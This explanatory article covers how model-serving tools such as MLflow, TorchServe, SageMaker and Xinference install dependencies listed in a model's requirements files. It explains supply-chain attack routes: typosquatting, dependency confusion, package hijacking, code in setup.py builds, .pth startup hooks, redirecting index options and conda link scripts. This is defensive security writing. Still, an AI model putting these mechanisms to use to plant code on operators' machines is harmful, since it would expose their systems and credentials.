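# Automatic dependency installation from requirements files shipped with models

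## What does a requirements file shipped with a model do?

A machine-learning model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, that a training program has adjusted until they produce useful predictions. Using the model requires software to load the weights, pass input through them and turn the result into an answer. For most models, that software is Python code that depends on other people's libraries. Publishers therefore often ship the weights with a requirements file, a text file usually named `requirements.txt` that lists the Python software the model needs. An installer reads the list, then downloads and installs each item.

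Some serving tools (programs that load a model and answer prediction requests) install a model's listed dependencies automatically. Hugging Face's *Inference Endpoints (dedicated) documentation* describes one case. When a customer deploys a model from Hugging Face's large public model-sharing site, the company's hosting service looks for a `requirements.txt` in the model's repository and installs the packages it lists. The installed software runs with the serving process's rights. Whoever wrote the list or controls a package on it can therefore get code onto the operator's machine, even if the model's weights are harmless.

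### Why a saved model needs particular library versions

The list is needed because a saved model can depend on library code that isn't in its file. For example, models trained with scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning, are often saved with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file normally holds the object's data and the names of the library classes and functions it uses, but not their code. When another machine loads the file, Python looks up those names in the libraries installed there. Loading fails if the library is missing, and the stored data may no longer fit the code if the library's version is different.

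scikit-learn's *Model persistence* says that the machine that loads a model should have the same packages, at the same versions, as the machine that trained it. A model saved with one version of scikit-learn may load in another, but the project does not support this, and the model could give different results or crash the Python process. The same caution applies to numpy and scipy, the numerical libraries that scikit-learn depends on. Saving the model in ONNX format avoids the problem, because ONNX stores the model's computation instead of the Python object and the model can then run without Python, but the format does not cover every scikit-learn model. Models saved as Python objects need a record of the package versions shipped with them.

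### Packages, indexes and installers

Here, a package is a unit of Python software that an installer downloads by name and version. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary* calls this a distribution package, to distinguish it from an import package, which is what a program's code refers to. The two names often match but don't have to, so guessing one from the other can give the wrong name. For example, the package to install for scikit-learn is `scikit-learn`, but code imports it as `sklearn`.

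A package index is a server that offers packages by name. The public one is PyPI, the Python Package Index, which holds roughly 9.9 million releases (PyPI, 2026). Any developer may publish there, and each name belongs to a single project. The standard installer, pip, gets packages from PyPI by default.

Packages come in two file formats. A wheel is a prebuilt archive that pip unpacks into place. A source distribution is an archive of source code. To install one, pip first builds a wheel from it on the installing machine, using a build program that the source distribution specifies. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Package Formats*, pip falls back on the source distribution when it cannot find a suitable wheel.

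Many data scientists use a second installer, conda. It packages more kinds of software than pip does, and Python Speed's *Pip vs Conda* stresses that this includes the Python interpreter itself. Conda gets its packages from storage locations called channels rather than from a single index. Conda's *Channels* describes two common ones: `defaults`, which the company Anaconda hosts, and `conda-forge`, a community channel with thousands of contributors. A conda environment file, usually `environment.yml`, lists conda packages and the channels to get them from. It often also has a pip section, which conda passes to pip, so a model with a conda file may well need packages from PyPI too. Since version 26.9, conda can also install some PyPI packages directly through a channel called `conda-pypi`. Conda's documentation warns that this channel adds no vetting beyond PyPI's own.

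In the simplest requirements file, each line names a package. A bare name accepts any version, `>=2.8.1` sets a minimum, and a version pin such as `numpy==1.24.3` accepts exactly one version. pip's *Requirements File Format* also allows a line to be the web address of an archive, a path to a file on disk or the address of a code repository. A line can also pull in a second requirements file or set an installer option that affects the whole run, such as `--find-links`, which gives pip another place to look for packages. The file can therefore determine both which software is installed and where it comes from. It can also contain references to environment variables, which pip fills in from the host machine. Developers use these references to keep access tokens out of the file, but if an address contains one, pip would send the host's value to whatever server the address points at.

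### The example model in MLflow's documentation

MLflow is an open-source tool that packages models and serves them. It saves each model as a directory, and for a small scikit-learn model the documentation of MLflow shows a file called `MLmodel`, which describes how to load the model, a file called `model.pkl`, which is the pickled model, and three environment files. The directory as a whole is a model package: weights, metadata and dependency files together. The shortest environment file, `requirements.txt`, is only three lines long:

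```
mlflow==2.9.2
scikit-learn==1.3.2
cloudpickle==3.0.0
```

MLflow worked out this list automatically when the user saved the model. The list includes MLflow itself, cloudpickle (a variant of pickle that can also store user-written functions), and the library used to train the model. Each of the three lines pins a version.

The second file, `python_env.yaml`, contains no model libraries of its own. It fixes the Python version and the build tools, then points to the first file. The remarks after each `#` are explanatory additions:

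```
python: 3.9.8            # version of the interpreter
build_dependencies:      # tools for installing and building
  - pip==23.3.2
  - setuptools==69.0.3
  - wheel==0.42.0
dependencies:            # everything in the other file
  - -r requirements.txt
```

The third, `conda.yaml`, is MLflow's name for the conda environment file, and it is for operators who choose conda to rebuild the environment:

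```
name: mlflow-env
channels:                # where conda looks
  - conda-forge
dependencies:            # conda installs these two
  - python=3.9.8
  - pip
  - pip:                 # pip installs the rest
    - mlflow==2.9.2
    - scikit-learn==1.3.2
    - cloudpickle==3.0.0
```

The operator's choice of environment manager determines which files MLflow uses. With virtualenv, a tool that creates isolated Python environments, MLflow uses `python_env.yaml` and, through it, `requirements.txt`. With conda, it uses `conda.yaml`. Pip fetches the three model libraries either way, because conda-forge supplies only Python and pip. The conda file adds a second source to trust, the conda channel, which is recorded when the model is saved. MLflow switched its standard channel from `defaults` to `conda-forge` in version 1.18 because Anaconda had changed its licence terms, so a model saved before then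 may still list `defaults`.

None of the three files lists everything that gets installed. The packages in `requirements.txt` are the model's direct dependencies. Those packages need others, which may need others again, and pip installs them all. These additional packages are called transitive dependencies. MLflow can write out a longer version of the list, which adds numpy, scipy, joblib and threadpoolctl to the original three packages and notes that more follow. By default, though, the model's files don't record the versions of these transitive dependencies. On the day of the install, pip picks versions that satisfy scikit-learn's own, looser requirements. This can cause problems even without an attacker, because numpy and scipy are the two libraries whose versions scikit-learn specifically warns about. Two operators who install the same three pinned lines a month apart can also end up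 running different code.

A dependency tree of about seven packages is small. *PyPitfall* (Mahon, Hou and Yao, 2025) reports an average of 2.6 direct dependencies and 129.6 transitive ones across 378,573 PyPI packages. The transitive figure overstates the number of different packages because it counts a package again each time it appears on another branch. One packaging library, setuptools, makes up about 15% of all the entries. The averages also leave out the 38.6% of packages whose dependencies the researchers could not resolve. Even so, an installer has to consider many more packages than a package's author lists, and whoever writes a model's requirements file sees only the listed ones.

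### Who has to be trusted, and for what

Anyone who installs from a model's requirements file trusts the publisher to supply an honest list with the right package names and sources. Even when MLflow infers the list, the publisher can add to it or replace it entirely when saving the model. The publisher can also put a wheel inside the model directory and list its path as a requirement, in which case the package need not exist on any index. Sometimes the list comes from someone who neither trained nor published the model. In *Create requirements.txt*, nbroad, a Hugging Face employee, proposed adding such a file to a model's repository so that the model would work on Inference Endpoints, and remarked that people could use the proposal without the owners merging it.

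The operator must also trust the package maintainers to write harmless code and to keep control of their accounts and release systems. This applies to transitive dependencies as much as to direct ones. Both run with the same rights, even though an operator who serves the example model surely knows of scikit-learn and may never have heard of threadpoolctl.

The index only has to deliver the right file for a given name and version. pip's *Repeatable Installs* points out that an operator who pins every version still trusts the index and the certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for a website's identity on an encrypted connection. Pinning also relies on the index to prevent a package from changing without a new version number, which PyPI does.

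PyPI does not approve packages before they appear. Publishing requires only basic registration and a verified email address, as Mahon and colleagues note. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives a rate of 700 to 800 new projects a day, about twice the 2025 average, based on the little over 130,000 new projects that PyPI (2025) counted that year. The index automatically flags new names that look like imitations and rejects some malformed uploads, but it relies on outside researchers and users to report malware. In 2025 it processed more than 2,000 malware reports, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. This is quick for a volunteer-heavy service of that size, but the times are measured from the report, and a serving tool that builds an environment before a malicious package is removed will install it like any other.

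The operator is the person who runs the install or configures a tool that does. The people who use the service, and the organisation that owns the machine, trust the operator to decide which model packages to accept, where to install them, and what data and passwords that machine can reach. Sophos, a security company, advises developers to test and review everything they download before approving it for use. Automatic installation removes the natural moment for that review, because the packages are installed along with the model the operator asked for.

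### Why safe weights do not remove the risk

Much of the security work on shared models has focused on the weights file, because loading weights from a pickle file can execute arbitrary code. Hugging Face released an alternative format, safetensors, in September 2022 to share weights that "couldn't execute arbitrary code", according to its *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). A safetensors file holds weight values, a simple header, and little else that a loader could misread. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an external audit found no critical flaw leading to code execution. *PickleBall* (2025), a study of ways to load pickle files more safely, also describes the format as secure.

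If the publisher of the example model replaced `model.pkl` with a file that cannot execute code, pip would still install the same packages from the same index, because `requirements.txt` would be unchanged. A serving tool that builds the environment first would install them before reading any weights. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) makes a similar point about custom code that runs while a model loads, which safetensors does not secure because it protects only the weights. A requirements file is harder to recognise as a danger than custom code because it need not contain any code. A malware scanner would find nothing in the line `numpy==1.24.3`, since any malicious code would be in the package on the index and not necessarily in the model's own files.

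A bad package can arrive in three ways:

- Typosquatting: an attacker publishes a malicious package under a name that resembles a trusted one.
- Dependency confusion: an installer takes a public package in place of a private one with the same name.
- Package hijacking: an attacker publishes a malicious release of a genuine package through its own account or build system.

According to PyPI, most malware on the index comes as new packages, either typosquats or packages that the attacker hopes to persuade people to install. Hijacking a popular package instead reaches people who already depend on it. Sophos' *PyPI open source code repository deals with manic malware maelstrom* describes how people who trust such a project infect themselves by taking the next update automatically. Typosquatting needs a wrong name somewhere in the dependency tree, by mistake or on purpose, and a careful reader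 of a model's requirements file may catch it if it is in that file. Dependency confusion and package hijacking work even when an honest publisher has spelled every name in the file correctly.

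## Which serving tools install a model's dependencies, and when?

A bad package does nothing until an installer fetches it, so a serving machine's exposure depends on whether its serving tool runs an installer, how often, and what the installer can reach then. Tools differ in these respects even when they read the same `requirements.txt`. The environment build is the step in which a serving tool creates a Python environment and installs a model's dependencies in it. MLflow has the most ways to trigger this step.

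### How MLflow writes the list

MLflow calls saving a model with its metadata "logging". To find a logged model's dependencies, MLflow normally loads the model in a second Python process and records which packages the process imports. It writes those packages to `requirements.txt`, with the versions installed on the developer's machine. If the developer supplies an example input, MLflow also runs a prediction to catch libraries that Python imports only when the model is in use. If the attempt fails or times out, MLflow can fall back on a standard list for that type of model and issue a warning.

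According to MLflow, the method can miss optional components of a library, in which case the served model stops with a "module not found" error.

MLflow gets the dependency list differently when the developer uses uv, a newer and faster alternative to pip. A uv project has a lockfile, `uv.lock`, which records the exact version of every direct and transitive dependency. By default, MLflow looks for this file and the project's `pyproject.toml` in the working directory. If it finds both, and uv 0.6.10 or later is installed, it exports the list from the lockfile and skips the import test. The exported list can include the addresses of private package indexes. MLflow also copies both files into the model package so that a later load can recreate the environment with `uv sync`. Developers who don't use uv projects can turn on a separate option that locks the inferred list.

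MLflow then merges duplicate entries in the list and adds a pin for itself if there is none. When two entries set different version limits for the same package, MLflow uses pip to check whether both can be satisfied. The check runs in pip's dry-run mode, which installs nothing but still consults the package index. MLflow has a setting to skip the check on machines without internet access. So pip may already process the list on the developer's machine, before anyone serves the model.

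### Which MLflow commands build an environment

When MLflow runs predictions from a saved model, the operator can choose one of four environment managers: `virtualenv`, `uv`, `conda` or `local`. The default, `virtualenv`, uses pyenv to supply the right Python version. `uv` does the same work, and MLflow prints a recommendation to use it because it is much faster. With `local`, MLflow uses the Python environment that is already running instead of creating a new one.

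Loading a model with `mlflow.pyfunc.load_model`, the function that most Python programs use to open an MLflow model, does not run pip or install anything. According to its source code, MLflow downloads the model package, compares `requirements.txt` with the packages already present, and logs a warning for each mismatch. It also warns if the Python version differs. It then loads the model into the running process even if there are mismatches. Passing `suppress_warnings=True` skips the comparison. Loading can still run the publisher's code, because a pickle file may contain some and because MLflow adds the model's own `code` folder to the places where Python looks for modules.

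These commands do build an environment:

- `mlflow models predict`, and the Python function of the same name, build one and run a batch of predictions in it.
- `mlflow models serve` builds one and starts a web server in it.
- `mlflow models build-docker` builds one inside a container image, a packaged file system from which an operator can start any number of identical containers.

With the last of these, an operator can also build the image without a model and attach a model directory when the container starts, in which case the model's dependencies can't be installed until then. The `local` setting also works differently in a container. There is no prepared environment to reuse, so MLflow installs the model's packages into the container's own Python. The command-injection flaw CVE-2025-15379 affects this step.

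Large batch jobs can also install a model's dependencies, even though `load_model` does not. Many of these jobs run on Spark, which spreads data processing over many machines, and MLflow, which Databricks created, can wrap a model as a Spark function. Databricks' *Log, load, and register MLflow models* tells users to pass `env_manager="virtualenv"` when they do this, which restores the model's dependencies for that function. Databricks can also generate a scoring notebook for a registered model, and the notebook includes code that installs from the model's `requirements.txt`.

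If the operator uses virtualenv with a model that has a conda file but no `python_env.yaml`, MLflow takes the Python version, the build tools and the pip section from the conda file. It does not install the other conda packages, and it logs a warning to say so.

### What the installer can reach

A virtual environment keeps one model's library versions apart from another's, but it is not a security boundary. The installer and the packages run under the same user account as the command that started them, with access to the same files and network.

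They also get the same environment variables, named settings that a program inherits from the one that launched it. Operators often keep passwords and access keys in these variables. MLflow runs its environment commands with a copy of all the caller's variables, and inside Databricks it adds the variables needed to reach the server that stores the models. An operator can override individual variables for a prediction run, and MLflow's example of this option passes in an OpenAI access key.

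This matters as much in testing as in production. Databricks' *Pre-deployment validation for Model Serving* recommends running `predict` before deployment to catch missing or conflicting dependencies. MLflow also advises testing a model in a "sandbox environment" and suggests running `predict` in a virtual environment to do so. This is sound advice for a developer's own model, but validating a stranger's model installs the publisher's listed packages for the first time, on the developer's machine and with access to the developer's keys.

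### TorchServe installs only when told to

TorchServe is a server for models made with PyTorch, a library for training neural networks. Amazon and Meta ran the project jointly. A publisher uses `torch-model-archiver` to pack the weights, the code that handles requests and any extra files into a `.mar` model archive. The tool's `--requirements-file` option adds a requirements file to the archive.

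According to PyTorch's *Advanced configuration*, the server installs the packages in that file only if the operator sets `install_py_dep_per_model` to true, and the default is false. PyTorch has a troubleshooting entry for users who added a requirements file and found that it had no effect, which tells them to turn the setting on. Some platforms have turned it on for their customers. For example, the sample configuration in D2iQ's *Serving PyTorch Models*, archived documentation from a company that sold a machine-learning platform, sets it to true, so operators who use that configuration lose the protection of the default.

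Once the setting is on, TorchServe runs pip as it loads the model. The original command was:

```
python -m pip install -U -t <target-dir> -r requirements.txt
```

The `-t` option makes pip install the packages in a directory belonging to the model. TorchServe then adds that directory to Python's search path, ahead of the server's own packages. But pip checks only the target directory for installed packages, so it downloads every dependency again, in the newest version the requirements allow.

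*Enable model custom dependency installation using virtual environment* (namannandan, 2024) shows how installing a model's dependencies can override the PyTorch version already on a machine. The test requirements included `segment-anything-py`, an image-segmentation package that accepts any version of PyTorch from 1.7 up. The machine already had PyTorch 2.1.0, built for its installed GPU software. Pip installed PyTorch 2.1.2 alongside it, built for a newer generation of the GPU software, and the new copy took precedence over the old one. The model's requirements file did not specify a new PyTorch. The new version came in as a transitive dependency with a loose version limit.

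The project merged the fix in February 2024. It lets a model use a virtual environment with access to the server's existing packages, so pip installs only what is missing or too old. Because pip had less to fetch, a model called lama loaded in 1 minute 2 seconds instead of 2 minutes 29 seconds, and its directory shrank from 6.6 to 2.1 gigabytes. Those figures come from single runs on one type of cloud machine. Fewer downloads also mean fewer chances of fetching a bad file, although nobody in the discussion raised that as a reason. namannandan also raised the possibility of using `--no-deps`, an option that makes pip install only the listed packages. That would have broken existing archives, because publishers would have had to list every transitive dependency.

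The operator decides whether TorchServe installs a model's packages, but the publisher decides where they go, because the `useVenv` option is set in a configuration file inside the model archive. The packages go either into a virtual environment or into the directory whose packages take precedence over the server's own copies.

PyTorch warns that the worker processes that run model code can see all the server's environment variables by default, and that these may include AWS keys. The `blacklist_env_vars` filter can hide variables from the workers, but relying on it during installation is unwise because the server's model manager, rather than a worker, launches pip.

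TorchServe's `allowed_urls` setting also accepts models from any web address by default. PyTorch later closed the easiest way to exploit this. Recent releases require an access token for requests and don't let callers add models while the server is running unless the operator allows it. TorchServe is no longer maintained and no security patches are planned, but its project page still lists it as the default way to serve PyTorch models on Amazon SageMaker and Google's Vertex AI. Operators who got TorchServe through a platform may not know they have it.

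### The hosted services

Databricks Model Serving hosts MLflow models as web services. According to Databricks' *Log model dependencies*, the service installs all the public PyPI packages listed in a model's `requirements.txt`. It does this while building a container image for the model. According to Databricks' *Package your model for Model Serving*, the build fails if the model's `conda.yaml` lists `mlflow-skinny`, a cut-down edition of MLflow, instead of the full package.

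The packages can come from sources other than PyPI. If a workspace administrator has set a default package repository, Databricks uses it automatically for these builds. Databricks' *Use custom Python libraries with Model Serving* describes a utility that stores the model's dependencies with the model as wheels, so the build does not have to select them from an index.

In Amazon SageMaker, Amazon's cloud machine-learning service, the ready-made containers for the common frameworks install dependencies from a `requirements.txt` in the model archive. The file must be in the folder for the publisher's own inference code, which SageMaker's Python toolkit calls `code`. Each container runs pip on the file when it starts, before it takes requests. The container can also use the permissions of the endpoint's AWS role, which typically allows access to at least some stored data. Operators can cut the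 container off from the network, but installation from PyPI then fails.

When a model is deployed, Hugging Face's Inference Endpoints install the packages listed in its repository's requirements file. This file usually accompanies a custom handler, `handler.py`, in which the publisher defines how to load the model and answer each request.

### Ray Serve and Xinference

Ray Serve is the serving component of Ray, a framework for running Python programs across a cluster of machines. Unlike with the other tools, the person deploying the service writes the dependency list, and Ray Serve does not look for a requirements file in the model. Ray's *Handle Dependencies* describes supplying the list through a `runtime_env`, a block of configuration that can include pip packages. Each deployment can have its own list, and the documentation gives an example that runs versions 2.25.1 and 2.26.0 of the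 requests library side by side.

A publisher can still influence the result if the operator copies the list from the model's instructions. The operator's own list can also leave versions unspecified. One of Ray's sample configurations lists `torch` and `transformers` without versions and fetches the application code from the latest state of a GitHub repository, so the same configuration can start different software from one day to the next. Ray advises against packages that install from source at run time, but the reason it gives is that they are slow and can exhaust the cluster's resources.

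Xinference, an open-source server for language models and other generative models, creates a virtual environment each time it loads a model and installs the model's dependencies there, according to its *Model Virtual Environments*. This feature was opt-in when introduced in version 1.5 and has been on by default since version 2.0. Operators can turn it off for the whole server with one environment variable. Xinference is still being developed, unlike TorchServe, which left operators to decide whether to install dependencies and gets no more releases.

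### The tools compared

The last column lists what a malicious package could read when it runs, during installation or while the model is in service.

| Tool | File read | On by default? | When | Network access | Isolation | Credentials within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow | `python_env.yaml` and `requirements.txt`, or `conda.yaml` | Yes for `predict`, `serve` and `build-docker`; no for `load_model` | Start of the command, or image build with `build-docker` | Package index | Virtual or conda environment; a container with `build-docker` | The caller's environment variables and files |
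| TorchServe | `requirements.txt` in the model archive | No | Model load | Package index, unless the archive contains the packages | Target directory or virtual environment | The server's files and, unless filtered, its environment variables |
| Databricks Model Serving | `requirements.txt` and `conda.yaml` | Yes | Image build | PyPI or the workspace's repository | Container | Secrets the operator gives the endpoint |
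| Amazon SageMaker | `code/requirements.txt` | Yes, in the framework containers | Container start | Package index; fails under network isolation | Container | The endpoint's AWS role |
| Hugging Face Inference Endpoints | `requirements.txt` in the repository | Yes | Deployment | Package index | Container | Secrets the customer gives the endpoint |
| Ray Serve | None from the model; the operator's `runtime_env` | Only if the operator lists packages | Run time | Package index, from the cluster | Environment per deployment | Whatever the Ray process can reach |
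| Xinference | The model's package list | Yes, since version 2.0 | Model load | Package index | Virtual environment per model | Whatever the server process can reach |

A container protects more than a virtual environment does, because code inside it normally can't read the host's files. That code can still read any secrets the operator passes into the container, and a model that answers customers' requests usually needs some.

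### Why the timing matters

Suppose an operator serves the scikit-learn model from MLflow's documentation, whose requirements file pins three packages but not numpy or scipy. If the serving tool installs dependencies at load, pip selects a numpy version each time the service restarts on a clean machine and each time the operator or hosting platform adds a replica (an extra copy of the service) to handle more traffic. Replicas started on different days can therefore run different code under the same model name. If the tool installs dependencies at image build, pip selects the versions once, and every replica gets the same files until somebody rebuilds the image.

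The more often a service installs dependencies, the more likely it is to install a malicious release that is available only briefly. If a malicious numpy release that pip would select is available for four hours in a 30-day month, one image build at a random moment that month has a 4 in 720 chance of installing it, or about 0.6%. With 100 separate load-time installations at random moments, the chance that at least one installs it is about 43%. Real restarts come in bursts, which lowers the second figure, and a local package cache would lower it further. Even so, a service that installs on every start repeats the risk each time.

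If an image is built while a malicious release is on PyPI, every replica gets the malicious package, and the image keeps it after PyPI removes the release. A replica that installs dependencies at load would get a clean version at its next fresh start, although an attacker may already have copied its keys by then. The image also misses security fixes until the next build.

The image is the better choice for most operators because they can examine it. They can test and scan the exact files before any customer's data reaches them. When a package is reported hijacked, they can search their stored images for it, whereas a replica that installed its own packages and has since shut down may leave no record of what it ran. Operators can also block the serving machine's internet access, since the machine has nothing left to download.

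Installing dependencies at build time moves the risk to the build machine, which often holds the password for publishing images and sometimes much else. An attacker who gets code onto that machine may be able to alter every image it builds.

Load-time installation also has practical drawbacks, which TorchServe's users and developers complained about first. In a request to the project, copied by Lightrun as *cache per-model dependency in model archiver*, a user asks for a way to avoid waiting several minutes for packages whenever a model loads. During the review of namannandan's change, the developer msaroufim said it was "always quite weird how we pip installed a bunch of stuff" at launch, and suggested letting users install the packages beforehand. namannandan agreed to look into it but pointed out that a virtual environment contains absolute paths to its Python interpreter, so it may not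 work if moved to another machine.

MLflow addresses that obstacle only on Databricks, where a function called `build_model_env` builds a model's environment in advance and packs it into an archive. Before using the archive, MLflow checks that it matches the Databricks software version, the type of processor and the model's declared dependencies. It checks the dependencies by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed here from the Python configuration and the list of requirements. The hashes don't cover the package files that pip downloaded, so two archives built a month apart from the same list that doesn't fix exact versions would pass the same check even if pip had installed different package versions.

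### Where automatic installation earns its place

Automating dependency installation makes sense because people who rebuild environments by hand make mistakes. Xinference gives the example of GOT-OCR2, a model that reads text in images and still needs version 4.37.2 of the transformers library, while many newer models need the latest version, so no single environment can serve both. Giving each model its own environment lets an operator run them on one server without resolving the conflict. Databricks similarly argues for `predict` on the grounds that rebuilding an environment from the model's own files exposes missing or conflicting packages during development rather than halfway through a deployment.

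Those benefits depend on the quality of the list. A file with exact versions for every package comes close to recreating the original environment, which the example model's three pins cannot do. Automatic installation can also break a deployment that would have worked with the packages already there, as TorchServe's second copy of PyTorch shows. When MLflow's list contains both a GPU-specific build of a package and the plain version number, MLflow keeps the plain one because pip can get it from PyPI, although the developer may have tested the GPU build. A virtual environment on a Mac will not reveal a problem that appears only on the Linux machine that serves the model.

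An image build also gives each model its own package versions and fails early if a package is missing, so these benefits don't require installing dependencies at load. Installing at load saves the operator from building an image for each model, which is convenient on a server like Xinference, where users may request any of many models at short notice. For a service that runs one known model for months, it saves only one build, and every restart can fetch new code.

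## How can installing a dependency run an attacker's code?

A package can run its author's code when pip builds it, when Python next starts, and when a program imports it. A source distribution can run code at all three points, but a wheel can do so only at the last two because pip doesn't need to build it.

### While pip builds the package

In older source distributions, the build instructions are a Python script called `setup.py`. Pip runs this script to turn the source into a wheel, and if the build fails, pip runs it again to clean up. The script can read files, open network connections or start other programs with the permissions of whoever ran pip. Newer source distributions name a build program, called a build backend, in `pyproject.toml`. The backend can be a well-known tool such as setuptools or code inside the source distribution itself. Pip also downloads any packages the backend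 needs and installs them in a temporary environment. These packages run during the build too, but they don't appear in the model's requirements file or the finished environment.

Pip uses a suitable wheel if it finds one, but the package's publisher decides whether to offer one. An attacker who wants code to run during installation can upload a source distribution without a wheel.

Pip keeps the wheels it builds in a local cache and reuses them, so on a long-lived machine the build code may run only once. A fresh container usually starts with an empty cache, so if a serving tool installs dependencies each time a container starts, the build code usually runs each time too.

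### Dry runs and downloads can run build code too

Two pip commands look like safe ways to examine a package before installing it. `pip download` saves the files without installing them, and `pip install --dry-run` reports what pip would install. Both have to work out the transitive dependencies, so pip needs each package's metadata, which lists what the package requires.

Pip reads a wheel's metadata from a file without running any code. A source distribution's metadata may not be final until it is built, because the values can depend on what happens during the build, as a participant explains in the Python forum thread *Why isn't source distribution metadata trustworthy?* Pip therefore gets the metadata from the build backend, which for an older package means running `setup.py`. As the blog post *Python packaging* points out, a user who runs `pip download` to inspect a source distribution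 before trusting it may end up running the code they wanted to inspect. Downloading the file from PyPI's website with a browser avoids this.

The same problem affects the dry run that MLflow uses to check two version limits for one package when a developer logs a model. MLflow passes only those two entries to pip, which does not need to fetch anything if the copies already on the developer's machine satisfy both limits. Otherwise, pip looks for a version that fits, along with its dependencies, and may run build code from any source distribution it considers. The developer would probably not notice, because MLflow shows pip's output only if the command fails. MLflow's optional locking step has a similar weakness because it calls uv, which can also build a source distribution to learn its dependencies.

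This makes the dry run a small risk for developers who log their own models with familiar libraries, but it is a bad way to vet an unknown package.

### When Python starts

To install a wheel, pip copies its files into `site-packages`, the directory where Python keeps installed packages. Copying the files does not run any of the wheel's code. However, whenever Python starts, it checks that directory for files called startup hooks and runs the code in them.

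The oldest kind is the `.pth` file, which mainly lists extra directories where Python should look for modules. According to Python's *site* documentation, Python also executes any line in the file that begins with `import` followed by a space or tab. Warsaw (2026) points out in *PEP 829*, a proposal to change this mechanism, that semicolons allow further statements on the same line, so one line can hold a whole program. Python runs that line every time it starts, even if nobody ever uses the package that installed the file.

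A package can also install a module called `sitecustomize`, which Python tries to import after processing the `.pth` files. System administrators normally create this module to adjust Python on their own machines, but Python does not check who installed it.

With `mlflow models serve`, pip installs the packages, and MLflow then starts Python in the new environment to run the web server. If a package has installed a startup hook, Python runs it before the server's code. A hijacked release of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, used a startup hook to run its code even if victims never imported the library. In a virtual environment, the hook affects only that environment's Python. With MLflow's `local` setting in a container, the packages go into the container's own Python, and every later Python program there triggers the hook.

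Whether installed code runs automatically when Python starts also depends on the installation directory. TorchServe's older method puts packages in a directory belonging to the model, and Python doesn't read `.pth` files from a directory just because it is on the search path. A `sitecustomize` module in that directory could still run if the directory is already on the search path when Python starts.

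An operator can skip all these hooks by starting Python with the `-S` option. But that option also stops Python from adding `site-packages` to its search path, so most serving programs would fail to find their libraries.

Python 3.15, released in October 2026, began replacing executable `.pth` lines with `.start` files, which name a function for Python to call at startup. Python 3.15 still executes the `import` lines in a `.pth` file unless a `.start` file with the same base name exists, and versions 3.18 and later will ignore those lines. A reviewer or scanner can follow a named function more easily than code packed into one line.

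But the function can do anything the old line could. When Python's Steering Council accepted *PEP 829*, it asked that the text acknowledge that a malicious installed package can still run code at startup. The old lines may also keep working longer for operators of served models than for most users, because MLflow's `python_env.yaml` sets the Python version and a publisher can choose an older one that still executes them.

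### When a program imports the package

Importing a module runs the code at its top level, which normally defines functions and classes but can do anything. A serving process imports many modules as it loads a model, and each library imports its own dependencies. The torchtriton package, which reached users of PyTorch's nightly builds in December 2022, ran its payload on import.

A malicious package that no program imports does nothing at this point, but an attacker can often get it imported. A package's name on the index need not match its import name, so a wheel with an unfamiliar name can contain a module called `numpy`. Depending on the order of installation, its files may replace some of the genuine ones. If that happens, the serving program runs the attacker's code when it imports `numpy`.

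Reading a wheel before installing it helps if the wheel contains only Python code. *Python packaging* notes that a reader cannot confirm that compiled code matches the source files supplied with it. This seriously limits inspection in machine learning, where numpy, scipy and PyTorch all rely on compiled code. An operator can tell pip to accept only wheels, which prevents build code from running, but startup hooks and imports can still run code.

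### What else a requirements file can contain

A requirements file can make pip download packages from somewhere other than PyPI, so a publisher doesn't need to get a malicious package onto PyPI. Several kinds of entry also make pip build a package from source.

| Entry | What pip does |
|---|---|
| `--index-url` | Uses another package index in place of PyPI for the whole run |
| `--extra-index-url` | Searches another index as well as the main one |
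| `--find-links` | Also looks for package files on a given web page or in a directory |
| `--no-binary` | Builds the chosen packages from source even if wheels exist |
| Web address of an archive | Downloads that file, whatever server it is on |
| Git address | Copies the repository and builds the package from source |
| Local path | Installs a wheel or builds a project from the machine's own disk |
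| `-e` with a project | Builds the project and links the environment to its source directory |
| `-r` | Reads a further requirements file |
| `-c` | Reads a constraints file, which limits versions but adds no packages |

The first two entries have the widest effect because an index option applies to every package in the run, including transitive dependencies. One line at the top can therefore change where the packages in an ordinary-looking list come from. Index options also have legitimate uses. For example, MLflow writes an `--extra-index-url` line into the model's requirements file when a developer's uv project depends on a private index.

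A Git entry can be just an address that starts with `git+https://`. According to pip's *vcs-support.md*, the package name before the address is optional because pip can usually infer it. If the entry doesn't name a commit or tag, pip takes whatever is on the repository's default branch at install time, so the repository's owner can change the code after an operator has reviewed it.

Nested requirements files can change in the same way, because pip accepts a URL after `-r`. A requirements file with one harmless-looking line can therefore load a list of dependencies that the publisher edits later.

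A requirements file can list a local path to a wheel inside the model, as in a Databricks example that lists a private library as `code/dependency.whl`. A malicious wheel delivered this way never passes through PyPI, where outside researchers might find it.

When MLflow merges duplicate entries, it leaves web addresses and local paths unchanged. It does not treat them as errors, since developers have legitimate uses for them.

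MLflow also installs packages listed in a model's `python_env.yaml`, so reviewing `requirements.txt` alone is not enough. One list in `python_env.yaml` contains the build tools that MLflow installs before everything else. When it reads the file, MLflow checks that this entry is a list but not which packages are on it, so a publisher can add any package.

The publisher can also choose the version of pip. Older versions accept a `--global-option` entry, which passes options to `setup.py` and disables wheels. A publisher who selects one of those versions can force a source build that a newer pip might refuse.

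### What conda adds

Conda packages are prebuilt, so conda does not normally compile anything on the serving machine. But a package can include link scripts, which are shell or batch scripts that conda runs when it installs or removes the package. The most common kind, the post-link script, runs after conda has put the files in place. An attacker can use it much like a malicious `setup.py`, without needing a source distribution.

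A package can also include scripts that run whenever someone activates the environment. MLflow activates a model's conda environment before it runs a command there, so these scripts can run before Python starts. Once Python starts, startup hooks work as they do after a pip installation.

The channels in a conda environment file can be well-known names or full web addresses, and conda normally prefers the ones listed first. Whoever controls a channel may be able to supply Python itself, because conda installs the interpreter as a package. An attacker who supplied a modified interpreter would not need a startup hook or an import to run code.

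Everything in the previous table also applies to the pip section, because Conda passes that section's entries to pip as a requirements file. They can therefore include index options, Git addresses and nested files. An operator who approves the channels but skips the pip section leaves these entries unchecked, and in the example from MLflow's documentation they include all three model libraries.

### A bug in MLflow's handling of the file

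All the behaviour described so far is intended, but CVE-2025-15379, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, concerns a mistake. According to GCVE (2026), huntr, a bug-bounty platform for AI software, published the entry on 30 March 2026.

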